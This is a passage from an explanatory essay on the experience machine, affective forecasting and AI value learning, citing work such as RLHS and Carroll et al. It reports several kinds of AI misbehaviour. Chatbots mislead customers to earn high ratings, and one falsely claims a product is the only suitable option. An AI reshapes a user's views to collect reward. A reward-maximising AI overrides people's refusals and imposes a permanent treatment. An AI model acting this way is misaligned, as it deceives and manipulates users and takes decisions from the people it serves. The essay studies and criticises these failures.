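The 30 points could instead reflect how much Ruth's work and friends matter to her, even though she understands that she wouldn't miss them. In that case, subtracting the points isn't a forecasting error. But projection bias could still change her decision, because with an accurate forecast she would have reached 95 − 30 = 65 and accepted. If her work and friends were worth 40 points to her, she would reach 95 − 40 = 55 and refuse even with an accurate forecast.

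This assumes that feelings and other values can be measured on the same scale, which some people would reject. If someone thinks that no amount of pleasure could make up for abandoning a child, correcting their forecast of how bliss would feel won't change their answer.

### When the permanent device isn't permanent

People can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a company sells an implant that it claims will provide permanent bliss. The implant initially raises a buyer's mood by 35 points, but this gain halves every year. It also causes mild headaches, which permanently lower the buyer's mood by 5 points.

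A buyer who believes the company expects to be 30 points better off for the next forty years, a total of 1,200 point-years. The actual gain totals only about 50 point-years, and the headaches subtract 5 points throughout, or 200 point-years. After three years the gain has fallen below 5 points, so the buyer feels worse than before the operation from then on. In this case, the usual correction for adaptation would fix the buyer's prediction.

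Refusing the implant could be sensible even for someone who thought that the company might be telling the truth. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the gain of 35 points is permanent, the expected gain over forty years is

0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 50 = 185 point-years

The headaches would cost 200, so the implant isn't worth having.

Students who doubted that Nozick's machine would work were answering a different question from the one posed by the thought experiment, which stipulates that it does. Outside a thought experiment, such doubts are often correct, because every known pleasure fades or has drawbacks. Some people may have learned to distrust promises of lasting happiness and find it hard to set that distrust aside for a hypothetical case.

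### When a wrong forecast still gives the right answer

The remaining premise, that a judgment based on systematically wrong forecasts is unreliable, isn't always true. When Ruth's only mistake was projection bias, her forecast was 14 points too low, but she still ranked bliss above her ordinary life. The error would have changed her ranking only if it had been larger than the 35-point gap between the two.

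An error also makes no difference if the person has another sufficient reason for their choice. If Ruth would refuse passive bliss for her daughter's sake however good it felt, even a very inaccurate forecast would not make her refusal less sound.

A better version of the premise is that a judgment is unreliable if correcting the forecast would probably reverse it. Ruth can test her refusal by assuming that bliss would feel like 95, that it would never fade and that she wouldn't miss anything, then asking herself whether she would still refuse. If she changes her mind, the forecasting errors probably explain her original decision; otherwise, they probably don't.

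The test isn't perfect, because people can agree to an assumption without taking it in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which Löhr found that 39 per cent of the laypeople who chose reality over the machine, and 46 per cent of the philosophers, gave reasons that ignored or added to the scenario's terms. Löhr's classification is fairly rough, but it suggests that Ruth should state her reasons as well as her answer. If she says she would get bored, she hasn't accepted that bliss would go on feeling good, but an objection that her daughter needs her doesn't depend on how bliss would feel.

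### Would later approval vindicate the choice?

Suppose Ruth accepts the treatment after all and says ten years later that it was the best decision of her life. Like the vampires who recommend becoming a vampire, she may be judging the decision by values the treatment gave her.

Even if Ruth's values stay the same, her mood may influence her verdict on the treatment. Nozick observes that in moments of great happiness almost everything seems wonderful, from the way the sun shines to the way dogs play. If someone feels like that all the time, their decision to accept the treatment will probably seem wonderful too. In passive bliss, Ruth might not think about the decision at all, and then there would be no approval to interpret.

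Ruth might also have approved of her choice if she had refused. People tend to grow fonder of what they can't exchange, and many of De Brigard's students wanted to stay in whichever life they imagined they already had. If Ruth would be content ten years later with either choice, we can't tell from her contentment which one was better.

Disapproval would be more informative. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the treatment is good by her present standards. She expects that 99 per cent of patients would approve if it were, and 90 per cent would approve even if it weren't, because bliss makes people approve of nearly everything. Hearing one patient approve should raise her estimate only slightly, to about 52 per cent. But if a patient said that she felt marvelous and still wished she had refused, Ruth's estimate should fall to

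0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 9 per cent

This conclusion is hard to dismiss because the patient would have reached it despite a mood that inclined her to approve of everything.

Ruth could get a less biased verdict if the bliss stopped for a while. In the 1974 version of Nozick's machine, people leave the tank every two years, for ten minutes or ten hours, to choose their next experiences. If Ruth did this with her old values and memories intact, she could compare both lives while not feeling blissful. But she would have just dropped from 95 to 60, and after two years of bliss her ordinary life might seem unbearably dull. She might choose to go back mainly to escape the contrast, when a few months of ordinary life might have changed her mind.

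## Which way the errors would push an AI that learns human values

A value learner can see that Ruth refused permanent bliss, but not why. To act on her refusal, it has to assume something about her forecast of how bliss would feel, and a wrong assumption can make it overrate or underrate an experience. Three fairly natural assumptions all make the learner underrate bliss in Ruth's case, but overrate a device whose pleasure soon fades.

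### A model of the choice

According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the most common model for inferring preferences from choices is Boltzmann rationality. It says that people usually pick the better option but sometimes don't, and that mistakes are rarer when more is at stake:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × expected utility)

If β is 0, people choose at random. As β grows, they choose the best option more and more reliably.

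Suppose Ruth's utility has two parts, how she expects to feel and everything else she cares about. Let F be the improvement in feeling that she forecasts from accepting bliss, and let C be its non-hedonic cost to her, such as the value of the work she would give up. The formula then becomes

P(accept) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (F − C)))

In the earlier example, Ruth's ordinary life feels like 60 out of 100, and two forecasting errors lead her to expect 51 from passive bliss that would really feel like 95. So F is 51 − 60 = −9, although the true improvement is 35. Suppose she has no non-hedonic objection, which makes C zero. If β is 0.1, she has a 29 per cent chance of accepting, so about 7,100 of 10,000 people like her would refuse. If they all forecast correctly, 97 per cent would accept.

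A learner that knows β can infer from the 29 per cent that F − C is −9. To learn anything about F or C separately, it needs a further assumption. The choice formula is standard, but the three learners below, their numbers and the formula's division into F and C are illustrations made up for Ruth's case.

### Three ways to read the same refusals

A literal learner assumes that people's forecasts are correct and that feeling is all they care about. It concludes that bliss would feel like 51, which is 44 points too low, and that people are better off without it.

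A trusting learner has somehow found out that bliss feels like 95, and it assumes that people know this too. Since they still refuse, it concludes that they must care about something else by more than 35 points. With the acceptance rate to go on, it can be more exact: 35 − C must equal −9, so C is 44. The true cost is zero. The 44 points are the difference between 95 and 51, so the learner has mistaken the whole forecasting error for a value. In general,

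inferred cost = true cost + (actual feeling − forecast feeling)

This mistake could affect advice unrelated to bliss. Suppose the trusting learner concludes that the 44 points are the value of Ruth's work. Later, Ruth asks whether to leave a job that lowers her mood by 30 points. The learner advises her to stay, because 44 is more than 30. But in this example she doesn't value the job apart from how it makes her feel, so staying would lower her mood without giving her anything she values in return.

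A shrinking learner corrects for people's tendency to overestimate how much ordinary events will affect their mood. Suppose that, in its data, people predicted a promotion would raise their mood by 35 points, but it raised their mood by only 10. The learner then multiplies every forecast change by 10/35, or 2/7. It shrinks Ruth's forecast of −9 to about −2.6 and calculates that bliss would feel like 57.4.

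| Learner | How bliss feels | Non-hedonic cost | Net benefit of bliss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 51 | 0 | −9 |
| Trusting | 95 | 44 | −9 |
| Shrinking | 57.4 | 0 | −2.6 |
| Truth | 95 | 0 | +35 |

The shrinking learner comes closest on the net benefit, but it still recommends refusing. It multiplies Ruth's negative forecast by a positive number, so the result is still negative, which weakens her refusal but can't reverse it. To recommend accepting, the learner would have to correct the direction of the change she predicted as well as its size.

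There is one exception. If Ruth also had a non-hedonic reason to accept, that reason could outweigh the forecast once the forecast is shrunk. Suppose her parents worry about her, and ending their worry is worth 5 points to her. Her total would be −9 + 5 = −4 before the correction and −2.6 + 5 = +2.4 after it.

Shrinking can also make a correct forecast wrong. Suppose someone correctly expects bliss to feel like 95, a gain of 35 points, and puts its non-hedonic drawbacks at 20 points. They have good reason to accept, because 35 − 20 = 15. The shrinking learner cuts the gain to 10, gets 10 − 20 = −10, and advises them to refuse.

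### The same learners and a device that fades

The errors go in the opposite direction for the implant that a company falsely sells as permanent bliss. Suppose buyers care only about how they will feel. They expect to gain 1,200 point-years over forty years, but they lose about 150 because the pleasure fades while the headaches continue.

| Learner | Feeling over forty years | Non-hedonic benefit | Net benefit of the implant |
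|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | +1,200 | 0 | +1,200 |
| Trusting | −150 | 1,350 | +1,200 |
| Shrinking | +343 | 0 | +343 |
| Truth | −150 | 0 | −150 |

All three learners would recommend the implant. The literal learner greatly overestimates its pleasure. The trusting learner takes into account that the implant makes people feel worse, but infers that they must want it for some other reason, perhaps as a status symbol. The shrinking learner is right to reduce the buyers' forecasts, which are too optimistic, but it can't turn a positive forecast into a negative one.

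A learner that understood why the forecasts were wrong would do better than one that applied the same multiplier to all of them. The buyers wrongly expect a fading pleasure to last, so the learner should lower their forecast of the pleasure over time and leave their forecast of the headaches unchanged. Ruth's mistakes have nothing to do with fading, so the same correction would make her forecast worse. No single multiplier can correct both forecasts, even if it is exactly right on average for promotions and football games.

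### Why choices can't separate an error from a value

Ruth's friend Lena gets the same offer. Lena correctly predicts that bliss would feel like 95, but her work and family are worth 44 points to her apart from how they make her feel. Her F − C is 35 − 44 = −9, the same as Ruth's, so she refuses exactly as often. The trusting learner is right about Lena but wrong about Ruth, and it can't learn to distinguish them by watching more people like them choose. If it initially assigned equal probabilities to a refusal coming from someone like Ruth or someone like Lena, those probabilities would still be equal after ten thousand refusals.

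Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this problem. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Even if an AI knew what the person would do in every possible situation, any reward function would fit that behavior when paired with a suitable planner. This is because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behavior.

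One might expect an AI to avoid absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and found that this doesn't help. Applied to Ruth, three of the simplest explanations would be:

- She wants nothing, and just happens to behave as she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in every situation, and always succeeds.
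- She wants to avoid everything she does, and always fails.

All three are short because they need little beyond a description of Ruth's behavior. A believable account also has to specify how strong each of her biases is in each situation, which takes much more information. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it, since nobody has precisely defined a believable account. They do show that simplicity can't distinguish any account from its opposite. Adding just two minus signs to a program that describes a woman who wants pleasure and pursues it sensibly makes it describe one who hates pleasure and pursues it by mistake.

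Their poker example is closer to everyday life. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, which favor her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that his cards are even better. She calls either way, although the two desires here are opposites. As with Ruth and Lena, we can explain the choice by changing either what she wants or what she expects to happen.

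Friends who know Alice could probably tell, since they might remember what she did when she knew Bob's cards. But to use that memory, they have to assume a great deal about how people usually think and what they usually want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and conclude that an AI needs some too, because it can't get them from behavior alone. People don't always share these assumptions. The paper cites research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. People may well also disagree about which refusals of bliss are mistakes.

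The theorem allows planners that no human being could have, and modest assumptions rule most of them out, so it doesn't show that inferring values is hopeless. Ruth and Lena are a harder case because both are believable. An AI could try to tell them apart by asking each how she expects bliss to feel. It would have to assume that they answer honestly and that their numbers mean the same thing, but that is assuming less than it would by guessing F or C.

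### Building the biases into the model

A year before that result, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) showed in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* what a learner can do when its designers supply such assumptions. Their program took as input the path a simulated person walked through a small grid of streets to a place to eat. It allowed for the possibility that the person had false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop was open. It also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value.

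Discounting of this kind can make people change their minds on the way. Suppose a donut is worth 10, a meal at a vegetarian cafe is worth 18, and k is 1. From a starting point four steps from the donuts and six from the cafe, the donut counts for 10/5 = 2 and the meal for 18/7 ≈ 2.6, so the person sets off for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, with the cafe still two steps away, the donut counts for 10 and the meal for 18/3 = 6, so the person now prefers the donut. A naive person doesn't foresee this change and ends up eating donuts, while a sophisticated person does and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

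In one test, the simulated person chose donuts twice and the cafe once. A model without discounting inferred a preference for donuts. Evans and colleagues' program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe, because a naive person heading for the cafe could have given in to temptation on the way. In a separate experiment, 120 people saw similar routes and rated several explanations. They rated the ones about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest, which suggests that the program's inferences were similar to theirs.

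This was important because it showed that an AI can infer a preference that goes against most of a person's choices. But 0.59 is not much better than a coin toss, and the program could only find the kinds of mistakes its designers had included. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, a list of known biases may leave out important ones. For permanent bliss, the list could also lead to a wrong correction. A designer who had read the research on affective forecasting would probably include the tendency to overestimate lasting effects, and correcting for that tendency fails in Ruth's case. Evans and colleagues also modeled how people weigh delayed rewards, not how they predict feelings, so their program couldn't predict how an unfamiliar state would feel.

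Knowledge of biases can also be dangerous. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compared versions of a model recommendation system that knew different things about its users. They concluded that knowing people's irrationalities makes an AI more dangerous than knowing their values does, because it can then exploit people without giving them anything they want. An AI working for the implant company, for example, would benefit from knowing that buyers expect pleasures to last. Gorman and Armstrong therefore recommend learning values directly instead of learning biases first and deducing the values from behavior. That would avoid the problem with Ruth and Lena, but only if some source of information about values had no errors of its own.

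### Asking people before, during or after

One possible source is what people say once they have had an experience. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyzed what happens when an AI's actions can change the person whose judgment it is trying to satisfy. Three of the goals they compare differ only in whose judgment counts:

- Initial reward scores every moment by the person's judgment at the start.
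- Real-time reward scores each moment by the person's judgment at that moment.
- Final reward scores every moment by the person's judgment at the end.

These correspond to forecast-based evaluation, ratings of momentary feeling, and retrospective approval, but only roughly, because a judgment in their model can cover anything the person cares about, while a momentary rating covers only feelings. The next table applies the three kinds of feedback to passive bliss for Ruth and Lena and to the implant. It assumes that someone who had received bliss would approve of it, which seems likely.

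| Feedback | Ruth | Lena | Implant buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation beforehand | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| Momentary ratings for forty years | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| Approval afterwards | Accept | Accept | Unclear |
| Best choice by the person's original values | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |

Momentary ratings reveal Ruth's forecasting error and the company's false promise. But they are a poor guide in Lena's case, because a rating of 95 leaves out the 44 points she would have given up. Her later approval is also a poor guide if bliss changes her values or puts her in a mood to approve of everything. The result for the implant is unclear because a buyer who can't have it removed may come to like it anyway.

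Momentary ratings also have to cover enough time. During the first year, the implant's pleasure averages about 25 points and the headaches take away 5, so buyers would rate their lives about 20 points higher than before. An AI trained on those ratings would recommend the implant. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with clickbait. It gets more clicks today but makes people trust the recommendations less later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will always choose it.

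Looking further ahead creates a different problem, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with a man called Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. The first time it does, he scores it −100. But this turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives +100 each time he sees more. If the AI adds up Bob's scores at each moment, changing him gives a better total by the third step. If only his final judgment counts, changing him gives a better result at once. Both goals can therefore reward an AI for making people easier to please, and permanent bliss would make them very easy to please.

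Relying on the person's initial judgment avoids some of this but creates other problems. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant motivates him to become one, and he finds that he can't stand the life. An assistant that followed his initial judgment would keep encouraging him, however unhappy he was. Similarly, a learner that relied on the forecast Ruth made at forty would keep bliss from her at seventy, even if she had changed her mind.

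Carroll and colleagues compared eight goals and found that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. One of the cautious goals is a rule they proposed, which lets an AI act only if every version of the person it could bring about would consider the result at least as good as doing nothing. This rule would protect Lena, but it would also stop the AI from treating Ruth, because the version of her that expects bliss to feel like 51 can block it. Their model counts a person's beliefs as part of the state from which she judges outcomes, so a mistaken forecast can block an action just as a real value can.

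### Training on hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI systems give better advice if they learn from ratings people give once they know the outcome. Developers often train chatbots by having people rate or compare their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people rate a recommendation before acting on it, they have to predict how well it will turn out. The chatbot can then earn a high rating by making them too optimistic.

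In the main experiment, a customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see which of three products had the feature, but the customer had to ask. Liang and colleagues trained one version of the chatbot on ratings made right after the conversation. They trained the other on ratings made after a separate AI model had simulated what would happen next, such as the customer discovering that the television lacked 8K resolution. They called this hindsight simulation. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. Its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by misleading people.

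Language models played the customers and gave the ratings during training. Liang and colleagues then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people, half using each version. Each person decided what, if anything, to buy and then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return their purchase. The researchers also scored each decision: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product without the required feature, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

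| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People were about equally happy with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. Then the ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell by more than a point, while the other's stayed the same. People who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Its ratings also had no significant correlation with how good people's decisions were, so an AI could have learned almost nothing useful from them.

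Hindsight didn't remove every incentive to mislead. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight recommended one for $950 and said it was the only suitable option, although another suitable one cost $770. The simulation had shown only what happened with the product the customer bought, so it didn't reveal the better one. Similarly, hearing from people who accepted bliss would not show what their lives would have been like if they had refused it.

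This is good evidence that feedback after an outcome can be better than feedback before it, but the experiment differs from Ruth's choice in important ways. A television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, and the customers didn't have to predict a feeling. Most of their mistakes came from what the chatbot told them, while Ruth's come from her own imagination. The researchers also gave each customer a fixed requirement, so buying the wrong television didn't change what anyone wanted, and their mathematical model assumes that preferences stay the same.

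Hindsight simulation would probably work for the implant. People have had many pleasures that faded, so a simulation could show a buyer what life would be like three years later. For permanent bliss, a simulation would have to predict how Ruth would feel and what she would value in a state that no one has experienced. An AI model that had learned about people mostly from their writing might just repeat their forecasts. If it did simulate a blissful, grateful Ruth, her approval would raise the same doubts as a real patient's.

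### Should an AI correct people's forecasts?

Suppose an AI had good reason to think that Ruth's forecast was wrong. It could leave her refusal alone, tell her about the error, or give her the treatment anyway. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) raises this question with the example of a man who smokes because he falsely believes that smoking hardly affects his health. The paper leaves open whether an AI should help him get what he wants or what he would want if he knew the facts.

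Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should follow people's aspirations and not their flaws. People say they want accurate advice, but when they rate answers they often reward agreement and confidence. Kazeev and Phan would therefore judge advice by its results, such as whether a business plan worked, rather than by how satisfied people were with it. Their argument gives an AI a reason not to be a literal learner. If Ruth refuses because she thinks she would miss her friends every day, an AI that accepts her refusal without question leaves her with a false belief about the offer.

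But Kazeev and Phan also see a danger in judging an AI only by results. It might learn that lies can be good for people, for example if patients stick to a treatment more reliably when someone exaggerates its benefits. They therefore treat honesty as a limit on what an AI may do, not as one benefit to weigh against others. An AI could explain to Ruth that she wouldn't feel the loss of her friends, but it couldn't trick her into accepting. They also say the user's goal should determine which results count, so their argument doesn't allow an AI to judge Lena's life by her mood alone when she has said other things matter more to her.

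In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) question whether people always have a fixed preference for an AI to discover. They review evidence that people form preferences partly while answering questions about them. Patients favor a treatment more when they hear how many people survive it than when they hear how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. "You would feel 35 points better" and "you would stop missing your friends" could both be accurate descriptions of passive bliss, yet Ruth might accept after hearing the first and refuse after hearing the second. Her answer would then depend partly on how the AI had chosen to correct her. Kanwal and Tran think AI can't avoid influencing people, but they want limits on that influence, including that people endorse the changes on reflection and that nobody manipulates them.

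The strongest reason for caution is how easily correcting someone can turn into overruling them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a person doesn't act perfectly rationally, an AI that only wants to maximize that person's reward will gain by taking over the decision. Ruth and Lena show how little confidence this might require. Treating Ruth against her will would make her life 35 points better by her own original values, while treating Lena would make hers 9 points worse. If q is the probability that a person who refuses is like Ruth, the average result of ignoring the refusal is

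35 × q − 9 × (1 − q)

This is positive whenever q is more than 9/44, or about 20 per cent. An AI that maximized the average would therefore force bliss on people even if it thought nearly four out of five of them had understood the offer and had good reasons to refuse. Since q can't be inferred from refusals alone, the decision would depend on the designers' guess at its value.

The calculation gives no weight to being overruled in itself, which most people would dispute. It also assumes that 35 points of pleasure can make up for what someone loses in family and work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a single number can represent everything people value, and without one the AI can't do this calculation. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also raises the question of who has the authority to decide what counts as a good life: the person, their community, an AI company or a democratic institution.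 An AI that overruled Lena would be deciding who has that authority without consulting her.

The AI would do better to ask each woman whether she would still refuse if bliss felt like 95. Ruth would change her mind and Lena wouldn't, so the AI could tell them apart without overruling either, as long as it didn't steer their answers. It could correct any misunderstanding in a later conversation, but it couldn't undo a permanent treatment.

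In the thought experiment, the AI can tell Ruth that bliss feels like 95 because that figure is an assumption of the example. With a real treatment that nobody had tried, the AI would also have to forecast the figure, with no earlier cases to check it against.
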